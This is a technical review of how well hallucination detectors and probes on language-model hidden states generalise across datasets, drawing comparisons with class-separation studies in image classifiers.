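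They trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on 50 descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000. To test detection, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 nonexistent people, whom they created by changing the middle names of those 2,000. They counted any answer about a nonexistent person as hallucinated. They kept the surnames the same so that these could not be used to tell the two groups apart.

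Detectors based on output probabilities, attention and linear probes all got worse as ρ rose. Some worked well at ρ = 0, and most were poor at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

A simple model suggests why. Suppose that a language model memorises only the people who are exceptions to their surname and answers from the surname for everyone else. Suppose also that a detector recognises every memorised person but can't tell the others from people who don't exist. If there are many possible cities, a share 1 − ρ of the real people are exceptions. Each of them scores above every nonexistent person, and each of the rest ties. Hence

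AUROC = (1 − ρ) × 1 + ρ × ½ = 1 − ρ/2

| ρ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |

Real models presumably also memorise some people who fit the pattern, which would make detection easier than in this calculation. But the calculation shows that an association can destroy separability even when the training data contains no false statements. The model uses the same association to give a birthplace for a real person and for a nonexistent one, so its hidden states are unlikely to differ much between the two.

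Refusal training failed similarly. Wang and colleagues added questions about unknown people, with "I don't know" as the answer, and tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from refusals, and the models gave almost no wrong answers about known people. The models therefore confused each group with the other, as we would expect if the hidden states for the two groups overlapped. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

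Only ρ changed in these experiments, so they are much stronger evidence than a comparison of two naturally occurring kinds of error. They establish that the association causes both the poor detection and the poor refusal, but not that poor separation causes poor refusal, since the association could cause each independently.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized model with refusal examples for one attribute, then two, and so on up to six, and tested all six attributes each time. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute hardly affected the others, even at ρ = 0, where the best detectors worked well. This counts against a simple link between separation and transfer. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning data always gave real answers for the remaining attributes, so the model may have learned to answer those questions no matter who they were about.

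### Associations in larger models

Nobody can set ρ for a model trained on text from the web. As a substitute, Wang and colleagues measured how often the names and terms in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer, dividing the number of articles containing both by the number containing either. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery, whose overlap with "computer scientist" is 0.0785. The correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, has an overlap of 0.0099.

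Four models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All four, including GPT-5, were more confident and gave more consistent answers when the question and answer were more closely linked. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every hallucination detector, including linear probes, got worse as the link grew stronger. On the fifth of questions with the strongest link, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

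This agrees with the surname experiments, but overlap in Wikipedia doesn't make a link *spurious*, since correct answers often share many articles with their questions too. Questions with high overlap may also differ from others in subject or difficulty, so the trend can't be attributed to learned associations alone.

### Why confidence fails in theory

Wang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, high confidence can't distinguish remembered facts from guesses based on an association. Each input is a point on a sphere, labelled +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, the labels follow a pattern 99% of the time, like birthplaces that follow surnames. Elsewhere the labels are random, with equal odds, so a model can only learn each one by memorising that point.

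The best prediction for a new point is its average label. Where the pattern favours +1, that is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

and where the labels are coin tosses, it is 0. The size of the prediction serves as the model's confidence. The theorem covers a form of kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from the labels of training points near it. If such a model fits every training label exactly and still generalises well, its confidence on new points approaches 0.98 where the pattern holds and 0 where it doesn't. A detector that flags every answer with confidence below, say, 0.9 would catch guesses in the random region but accept guesses in the patterned one.

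A model whose training points influence only their immediate surroundings memorises every training label and outputs zero almost everywhere else. Its errors are trivial to detect, but it never learns the pattern. Errors are therefore harder to detect in a model that generalises.

The theorem only covers cut-offs below 0.98. The model outputs exactly 1 or −1 for its training points and about 0.98 for new ones, so a cut-off of 0.99 could in principle separate them. In a real language model, random variation would probably hide such a small difference. The result extends to extremely wide neural networks that behave like kernel regression. It concerns only confidence, so a probe might still find other information in the hidden states.

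### Two directions of explanation

In the surname experiments, a spurious association leads to weak separation. Huang and colleagues propose the reverse, that weak separation makes a fine-tuned model rely on spurious correlations. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different cues at different stages. In pretraining, the model learns to use a surname to predict the answer. In fine-tuning, it would learn to use a cue such as the unusual style of planted errors to judge whether an answer is right.

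A model might learn in pretraining that certain surnames go with certain cities. Its hidden states for real and nonexistent people would then be similar, giving refusal training little difference to learn from. The model would instead learn to refuse based on some other cue, perhaps the phrasing of the questions, and refusal would fail when the phrasing changed.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this chain by adding a cue during fine-tuning. In the refusal examples, they linked one fixed phrasing to questions about one attribute, and kept the phrasing random for known people. As this link got stronger, the model refused to answer about fewer unknown people and became less accurate on known people. So a cue in the fine-tuning data can harm refusal, but whether it does more harm when separation is weak remains untested. Varying the surname link and the phrasing link together in the same set-up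 could test this. If Huang and colleagues are right, the phrasing should do more damage at ρ = 0.9 than at ρ = 0.

Associations from pretraining can't explain the differences between Huang and colleagues' training methods, but they might explain which tokens remain hard for all of them. In summarisation, unlike in trivia questions, the model can check "October" against the source document, however natural the word seems. To test whether TOPL learned to do this, one could group FAVA's wrong names and dates by the probability the pretrained Qwen assigns them, and compute a LoRA-A score for each group. If the score were high only for improbable errors, TOPL's adapters would have the same weakness with probable errors as the refusal-trained Llama.

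## Probes that separate well and fail on new data

Researchers have tested hallucination detectors on far more datasets than they have used to test Huang and colleagues' adapters. These detector studies don't examine the text that a fine-tuned model writes, so they are only indirect evidence of whether separability predicts more faithful writing. But they can show whether high separability on one dataset reflects factuality at all. If probes that separate well often rely on cues specific to their training data, a high LoRA-A score on FAVA could also come from such cues.

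### Task type as a cue in RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a collection of 17,790 answers from six language models, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. The prompts ask for an answer to a question, a summary of a news article, or a description of a business based on structured data in a format called JSON ("data-to-text"). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the last token. They compared these probes with ReDeEP, a published detector that estimates how far a model relied on its memory instead of the source. The table shows the AUROC for ranking whole answers:

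| Task | Linear probe | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Data-to-text | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| All three together | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Both detectors do better on the mixture than on any single task, because hallucination rates differ between tasks. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that labels every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and every other answer as factual reaches 0.71 without using the answers. A probe could easily learn this rule, since another linear probe on Llama-2-7B's hidden states identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly.

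Counting pairs shows where the 0.71 comes from. The published results imply that the test set has 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 data-to-text answers, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. That makes 226 hallucinated and 224 factual answers, or 50,624 pairs:

| Hallucinated answer | Factual answer | Pairs | Rule's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | Another task | 24,231 | Correct |
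| Data-to-text | Data-to-text | 3,321 | Tie |
| Another task | Another task | 20,291 | Tie |
| Another task | Data-to-text | 2,781 | Wrong |

AUROC = (24,231 + ½ × 23,612) / 50,624 ≈ 0.712

The rule does no better than guessing within any one task. But 73% of all pairs consist of answers from two different tasks, and the pooled figure depends mostly on those pairs.

The LoRA-A score may have a similar problem, because FAVA also mixes kinds of text. If the share of hallucinated tokens differs between its Wikipedia passages and its question-and-answer pairs, an adapter could raise its score by recognising the kind of text. Computing the AUROC within each passage and averaging the results would prevent this.

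### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues next tested the RAGTruth-trained probe on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on SQuAD. The SQuAD-trained probe also failed on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.45. Even within RAGTruth, probes trained on one task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

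The linear probe may have failed less badly than its AUROC of 0.51 suggests. In many of its results, AUROC is almost identical to recall. This would happen if Dubanowska and colleagues had computed AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores, and had averaged recall over the two classes. A badly placed cut-off could then produce 0.51 even if the probe ranked the answers fairly well. The probe's F1 score on SQuAD was 0.33, about what a detector gets by giving nearly every answer the same label.

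A bad cut-off is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The results for SAPLMA, an earlier hidden-state detector, don't show this pattern, but its score still fell from 0.75 on RAGTruth to 0.55 on SQuAD.

### Stronger probes on the same answers

Low scores within tasks could also mean that the probes were weak, not that the hidden states lacked the information. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got much better results on RAGTruth in *Grounding Probes*. They had a separate "observer" model read the source, the question and the finished answer. A linear probe then used the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. With 15,090 training answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on all tasks together, depending on the observer, and 0.77 to 0.88 within single tasks. Pooling the tasks still raised the result, but only from 0.859 to 0.894 for the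 best observer.

Averaging over tokens raised the score by at least 0.10 compared with reading only the second-last token. Dubanowska and colleagues also read a single token. Restricting the probe to 512 directions added between 0.03 and 0.10. Without that restriction, one probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly, at 0.9995, but scored only about 0.80 on test answers. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked as well as the restriction.

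Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported. The replies had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They tried only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap. Still, this is another case where a model's hidden states contained information that its output didn't reflect.

A different model reads the answer, so these probes can't depend on the state of the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model detected errors in another model's text nearly as well as in its own, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. Such probes don't necessarily detect anything a model could use to avoid the error while writing.

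### Word overlap in other benchmarks

Other collections besides RAGTruth also contain shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six collections, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. Its control was TXTEMB, a baseline that uses only the overlap in wording between answer texts, without access to the model. TXTEMB scored 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on MedHallu (medical questions) and 0.69 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). A probe that scores 0.96 on HaluEval may therefore have learned only differences in wording.

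Hussain and Kantarcioglu applied three checks to results above 0.85 on Llama-3.3-70B:

- They resampled the test answers 1,000 times and required the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 0.80.
- They shuffled the labels 30 times, which should bring the average AUROC down to about 0.5.
- They required the method to beat TXTEMB by more than 0.05.

Three of the eight results listed in the paper passed, all on HaluBench, where the prompt contains no answers. One was the paper's own probe, DRIFT (0.915), which uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. Another was a probe that compares hidden states before and after the answer (0.966), although the paper elsewhere describes this method as unsuitable for collections like HaluBench. The third was a combination of four methods (0.956). SAPLMA is not in the list but scored 0.911 on HaluBench, and SAPLMA and DRIFT each averaged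 0.88 there across twelve models.

On Qwen3-8B, the model with LoRA-A scores, SAPLMA reached 0.894 on HaluBench without any change to the model's weights, compared with 0.754 for TOPL's adapters on FAVA. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SAPLMA ranks whole answers and the LoRA-A score concerns single tokens. But they suggest that Qwen's hidden states may separate errors quite well before TOPL training begins.

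Some of the separation on HaluBench may still come from wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a score of 0.77 for the text-only baseline, TXTEMB, in their main table, but show it near 0.50 in one of their figures. If 0.77 is correct, DRIFT has a modest lead over this baseline.

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead of reading the prepared ones. FAVA's planted errors are also prepared text, and no LoRA-A score exists for errors that Qwen made itself.

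On RAGTruth, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, which seems to contradict the results of Rathmayr and colleagues. The most likely reason is the small amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT has 49,164 inputs per answer on this model. Unrestricted probes overfitted even with 15,090 answers, so failure with 400 is weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but one scores 0.78 in their table.

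Transfer between collections was also poor. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that collection and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. The best transfer, from HaluEval to HaluBench, reached 0.725.

### When two probes point the same way

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect several kinds of falsehood. Five datasets covered truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. Another covered sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In another, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected.

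Nearly every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, but transfer varied much more. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lying reached only 0.60 on definitions. Probes trained on the inverted prompts scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary datasets, so they mostly ranked true statements below false ones. Separation within each dataset can't explain these differences, since it was almost the same across datasets.

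The angle between the probes accounted for nearly all of them. Let w_A be the weights of a probe trained on dataset A, w_B those of a probe trained on dataset B, and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states in B, which serves as the test set. Ying and colleagues measured

alignment = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) × √(w_B · Σw_B))

Ordinary cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ. It weights every direction equally, although the hidden states have 8,192 entries and vary mostly along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions and still give almost the same scores, because the hidden states hardly vary there.

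On the real data, a linear fit on alignment explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for alignment and from 0.012 to 0.553 for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) develops a theory of how alignment relates to transfer AUROC and finds the same relation in eight combinations of models, layers and concepts.

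A short derivation shows why alignment between datasets is a different matter from separation within one. Suppose both classes in dataset B follow bell curves with the same covariance, and use this within-class covariance as Σ. The best probe for B is then w_B = Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the class averages, so d = Σw_B. Along w_A, the distance between the classes in standard deviations is

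(w_A · d) / √(w_A · Σw_A) = alignment × D_B

where D_B is the distance that B's own best probe achieves. If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.98, the probe from A does as follows:

| Alignment | AUROC of A's probe on B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.27 |

The separation that A's probe achieves on A appears nowhere in this formula. It could be perfect, and the probe would still be guessing on B if the two directions were unrelated. Strong separation on A can help in practice by making the direction easier to estimate, but it doesn't make that direction the right one for B. In the earlier example with two features, the classifier that relied mainly on wording had exactly this fault. (Ying and colleagues compute Σ from both classes together, which brings the relation between alignment and AUROC closer to a straight line.)

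The formula also helps explain why one result is weaker evidence against separability than it appears. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes probes that use a small selection of neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The probe trained on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, had the highest AUROC on its own data, 0.969, but only 0.626 and 0.646 on two sets of general questions. The probe trained on NQ-Open had the lowest AUROC on its own data, 0.702, but reached 0.809 on BioASQ. Stronger separation therefore appears to have led to worse transfer.

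However, BioASQ is also the easiest test set for every probe, so a fairer measure is the share of the available distance that a transferred probe keeps. By the bell-curve formula, the NQ-Open probe keeps 47% of the distance on BioASQ. The BioASQ probe keeps roughly 40% on TriviaQA and 60 to 70% on NQ-Open. On this measure, neither probe clearly transfers better.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a more worrying result for TOPL. A probe direction taken from paired examples of correct and hallucinated text had an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs but 0.477 on text the model had generated. The directions for the two kinds of text were almost perpendicular (ordinary cosine −0.095). TOPL also learns from prepared errors and then has to improve text that a model generates itself. If its adapters had learned a direction like the one from the paired examples, their separation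 on FAVA would be irrelevant to the errors Qwen makes.

A model may have a general representation of truth even if probes transfer poorly. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. So a general direction existed, but training on one dataset rarely found it. For TOPL, this is a reason to train on more kinds of error than FAVA contains.

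Fine-tuning can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat-tuned versions.

Alignment would be easy to compute for Huang and colleagues' adapters. One could fit the best combination of A's four outputs on FAVA tokens, fit another on labelled tokens from unfamiliar documents, and compare the two. This needs labels from the new documents, so alignment can explain why a probe transfers but can't predict whether it will transfer to unlabelled data.

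### Probes that do carry over

The strongest positive evidence comes from Obeso and colleagues' probes for false names, dates and citations. Besides linear probes, they trained LoRA probes, which add adapters to the layers below the probe and so, like TOPL, change the hidden states to make them easier to separate. The table shows the AUROC on four kinds of text:

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B, linear | Llama-3.3-70B, LoRA |
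|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

These probes were trained on long answers and on TriviaQA, so only HealthBench and MATH test them on new data. In the transfer tests described earlier, training linear probes on long answers instead of short ones lowered their scores on short answers by less than 0.05. The reverse swap lowered scores on long answers by about 0.10.

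MATH is the most convincing test because its errors are wrong solutions rather than false names, and its labels don't come from the web-search procedure that produced the training labels. A quirk of that procedure might explain the result on HealthBench, but it can't explain the result on MATH. The linear probe still did not beat every simple alternative on MATH. On the smaller Llama, it scored 0.845, while semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.852.

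LoRA probes give a rough test of whether extra separation from training carries over to new data. On LongFact, adapters raised the AUROC by about 0.04 for both models. On MATH, they raised it by 0.04 for the smaller model but only 0.01 for the larger. The added separation carried over, at least in part, to a very different subject. This is the closest parallel to TOPL among detectors, and it supports the idea that adapters trained on token labels learn something general.

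Other results from 2026 are mixed. *TriLens* (2026) describes a detector based on how uncertain the model's next-token prediction would be if one read it from each layer. Across twelve pairs of different training and test sets, its average AUROC was 0.848, and no pair fell below 0.79. It also compares TriLens with two other detectors:

| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
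| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

Here the detectors that separate familiar answers better also do better on new ones, as Huang and colleagues' idea would suggest. But there are only three detectors, and two unrelated rankings of three would agree this well by chance one time in six. TriLens also uses far more restricted information than a probe on full hidden states, so it has less room to learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

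By contrast, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a method that improved on a linear probe for familiar questions in most settings on several Qwen3 models. But after training on two sets of questions, neither method transferred reliably to a third. The datasets differ in answer format and in the kinds of error they contain, perhaps including how many are associated hallucinations.

How well Rathmayr and colleagues' probes transferred depended heavily on the task. Without further training, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. Their scores on summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.17 even though their training data, RAGTruth, also contains summaries. Good transfer on questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer well to summarisation, the task in Huang and colleagues' main experiment.

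### What LoRA probes do to a model's own text

Unlike a linear probe, a LoRA probe changes what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B by having GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's responses with the original's, and by testing both on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They also trained versions with a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities:

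| Version | AUROC on LongFact | Preferred to the original | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50% (identical text) | 70.9% |
| LoRA probe, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA probe, strong penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The two LoRA probes separate hallucinated from supported phrases about equally well, but only one made the model's responses clearly worse. Separation alone therefore doesn't determine the quality of the resulting text. These tests measure general quality and knowledge, not faithfulness, so they don't contradict TOPL's better factuality scores. They do raise the question of whether TOPL harms other abilities, because its training objective, as Huang and colleagues describe it, has no penalty to prevent this.

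Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some LoRA probes made the model more cautious. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a football match with full confidence. With the adapter, it still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm the answer. The evidence is a few selected examples, and the change appeared only when the probe read the last layer. TOPL's classification head reads an earlier layer, so this effect may not explain the improvement in its summaries.

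Nobody has measured the factuality of text from these adapters on a large scale. Using them to summarise the AggreFact documents would give the comparison several versions trained on token labels. Their separation is known, and they change the model's writing in different ways.

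## Class separation and transfer in image models

Huang and colleagues' table compares four training methods on one model. Image classification studies test their idea more broadly by measuring how well each of many networks separates its classes and how well it then performs on unfamiliar images. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared 72 networks trained with nine objectives. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, used 96 training runs for each of several network designs.

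The image results can show how separation and generalisation may be related, but they can't settle how the two are related in TOPL. A cat is visible in the picture, whereas a token is hallucinated only in relation to a source document. An image classifier also uses the separation between classes directly, because it outputs a class label, while a language model outputs the next word.

"Out-of-distribution" also covers two situations in this field. In the first, the classes stay the same but the pictures change, for example because they are blurred. In the second, the classes are new, and researchers usually freeze the network and train a new linear classifier on its *feature vectors*, which it computes just before its output step. Huang and colleagues' experiment resembles the first situation because the tokens of an AggreFact summary still divide into factual and hallucinated ones. It also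 resembles the second because TOPL learns its features by classifying tokens and then uses them for a different task, generating text.

### Separation measured on the shifted images

The most favourable evidence comes from Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They wanted to estimate a classifier's error on corrupted photographs without labels. Their method groups the photographs by the class the network predicts, then measures how far the groups lie from the centre of the whole collection:

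dispersion score = log( Σ mⱼdⱼ² / (k − 1) )

Here k is the number of classes, mⱼ is the number of images in group j, and dⱼ is the distance from that group's average feature vector to the average for all the images. For 100 images in two groups of 50, with each group's average 2 units from the overall average, the score is log(100 × 4), or about 6.0. If blurring the images halves both distances, the score falls to log(100 × 1), or about 4.6.

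Xie and colleagues trained three networks on each of three image datasets and tested them on 75 or 95 corrupted versions of the test images. The table shows R², the share of the variation in error that a straight line could explain, averaged over the three networks. It also includes two older predictors, the network's average confidence and the distance between the feature vectors of the training and test images.

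| Training images | Dispersion score | Average confidence | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.972 | 0.916 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.970 | 0.727 | 0.847 |

These correlations are very strong, but each is calculated for a single network across many test sets, so it shows which images that network will misclassify most often. Huang and colleagues instead compare several models on the same documents. The dispersion score is also calculated from the shifted images themselves. If a corruption pushes the groups together, a classifier that relies on the gaps between them will naturally make more mistakes.

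Unlike AUROC, the dispersion score ignores the spread within each class. Xie and colleagues measured how compact the classes were and found almost no relation to error.

Later work has not extended this result to comparisons between networks. Chou and colleagues tested many networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that accuracy on the original test images best predicted performance, though not fully reliably. The geometric measures that worked for new classes did not work in this comparison.

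*OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) compared 22 training methods, but it measured how well probes could predict an image's *domain*, such as photographs or cartoons, rather than class separation. Probe accuracy was generally positively correlated with accuracy on an unseen domain for three datasets (RotatedMNIST, ColoredMNIST and PACS), although a network that generalises well might be expected to ignore the domain. For the fourth, VLCS, the correlations were mostly negative.

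The positive result for PACS is weaker than it looks because Zhu and colleagues left out methods whose accuracy differed markedly from published values, and for PACS these included two designed to hide the domain. Still, the results suggest that a LoRA adapter wouldn't necessarily generalise badly just because its hidden states could be used to identify what kind of document a token came from.

### Tighter classes and new tasks

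When the classes themselves are new, strong separation on the training classes often goes with worse results. Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks with each of nine objectives on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured separation as

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class / average distance overall)

where the distance between two feature vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity. The result is 0 if the members of a class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if all of them point the same way. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on eight other collections, including foods, flowers and models of car.

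The table shows six of the nine objectives. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same classes as ImageNet. The last column averages accuracy over the eight other collections.

| Training objective | Class separation | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (standard) | 0.349 | 77.0% | 21.8% | 76% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 22.5% | 74% |
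| Extra penalty on final-layer weights | 0.572 | 77.7% | 23.1% | 72% |
| Penalty on large output scores | 0.601 | 77.7% | 22.8% | 71% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 24.8% | 66% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 22.4% | 48% |

Across all nine objectives, the rank correlation between separation and accuracy was −0.93 on the other collections but 0.42 on the sketches, or 0.83 with squared error excluded. More separation therefore usually went with much worse features for telling new classes apart, but slightly better recognition of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

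A further experiment varied the temperature setting of the cosine softmax objective. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.562 to 0.770. Accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between objectives because nothing else about the training changed. However, temperature may affect the features in ways other than separation.

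The likely reason is that a network can make its classes tighter by discarding differences within them. If every sports car ends up with nearly the same feature vector, the network can recognise sports cars easily, but a new classifier can't use that vector to tell one model of sports car from another. Slightly more separation helped on only one collection, which contains images of 37 cat and dog breeds. This fits the explanation, because 25 of those breeds are also ImageNet classes.

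Fine-tuning mostly reversed the damage. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset instead of freezing it, average accuracy was 86.2% after standard training and 85.6% after training with squared error. The choice of training objective had mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes a great deal anyway. Chou and colleagues later found that early differences between newer networks also largely disappeared during fine-tuning.

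Tight class separation isn't always safe, even when the classes stay the same after training. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, studied networks trained on data with spurious correlations, such as the one between blond hair and gender in CelebA photographs. They froze each network, trained linear classifiers on its different layers using only the original training data, and measured accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst. On CelebA, this accuracy was 56.0% for the last layer and 82.0% for the best earlier layer. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, the figures were 79.4% and 87.1%.

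Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using images from the shifted data, which favours the earlier layers. But this choice can't explain the whole gain on Waterbirds, because the layer just before the last reached 86.7%. They suggest that the last layer is too specialised to the training data. As evidence, they found that test images from rare groups, such as blond men, lay unusually far from the training images of the same group in the last layer. The distance was less unusual in earlier layers.

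### Neural collapse

Late in training, the feature vectors of each class can converge towards a single point. This extreme form of class separation is called *neural collapse*. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) defines it by comparing the variance within classes with the distances between class averages. Variance alone would be misleading, because halving every vector would reduce it without making the classes easier to tell apart.

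For a single score that is normally distributed in each class, the ratio of the variance to the squared distance between the class means is 1/D². Collapse therefore means D grows without limit and the AUROC approaches 1. TOPL's average LoRA-A score corresponds to a D of just under 1, which is far from collapse, though some of its later modules come closer.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argued in an early theoretical paper, *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, that collapse can extend to new images and even new classes, so that a few examples of a new class are enough to recognise it. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), this requires many training classes with many examples each, and the old and new classes must be random draws from the same larger population of classes.

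These conditions may explain why the theory and Kornblith and colleagues' results disagree. ImageNet has many classes, but car models are not drawn at random from the same population as ImageNet's classes, most of which are much broader. TOPL is even further from meeting them, because it trains on only two classes, factual and hallucinated.

Later studies have mostly supported the pessimistic view. Chou and colleagues review work on the "tunnel effect", in which the later layers of an image network compress feature vectors into fewer directions while accuracy on new classes falls. Most of that work compares layers within one network, but Chou and colleagues compare different networks, which is necessary for choosing between training methods.

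### Two geometric measures of overspecialisation

Chou and colleagues define separability through random projection, the operation that an untrained LoRA matrix A performs. They ask how many random directions one must keep for a linear classifier to have at least an even chance of separating the classes perfectly. The fewer it takes, the more separable the classes are. The number depends on the shape of each class's cloud of feature vectors:

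directions needed = number of classes × dimension / (utility × (1 + 1/radius²))

The *effective dimension* is roughly the number of directions in which members of a class vary, with most weight on the members that matter for telling the classes apart. The *effective radius* is the size of that variation relative to the class's distance from the origin. *Effective utility* lies between 0 and 1 and is low when training has compressed a class without making it much easier to separate.

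Low dimension and low utility both predict poor accuracy on new classes, but they have opposite effects on separability:

| Change | Separability of the training classes | Predicted accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effective dimension | Better | Worse |
| Lower effective utility | Worse | Worse |

So separability alone does not predict failure. Two networks could need the same number of random directions and still differ in both measures. Chou and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that a network relies on few features and uses them inefficiently, which they link to spurious cues. Huang and colleagues associate spurious cues with weak separation, whereas Chou and colleagues associate them with classes that training has compressed too far. Neither group directly tested which cues its models used.

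The controlled experiments used networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, optimisers and other settings. All exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on test images. Their accuracy on new classes varied widely. Both measures predicted it well across network designs, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted it only weakly and inconsistently. The restriction to well-trained networks matters because an untrained network also has a high effective dimension but generalises badly.

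Chou and colleagues then tested 20 publicly available network designs, each with two sets of ImageNet weights, of which version 2 is always more accurate on ImageNet. For each design, they predicted which version would do better on nine other image collections, but only if both measures clearly favoured the same version. This was the case for 14 designs, and the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

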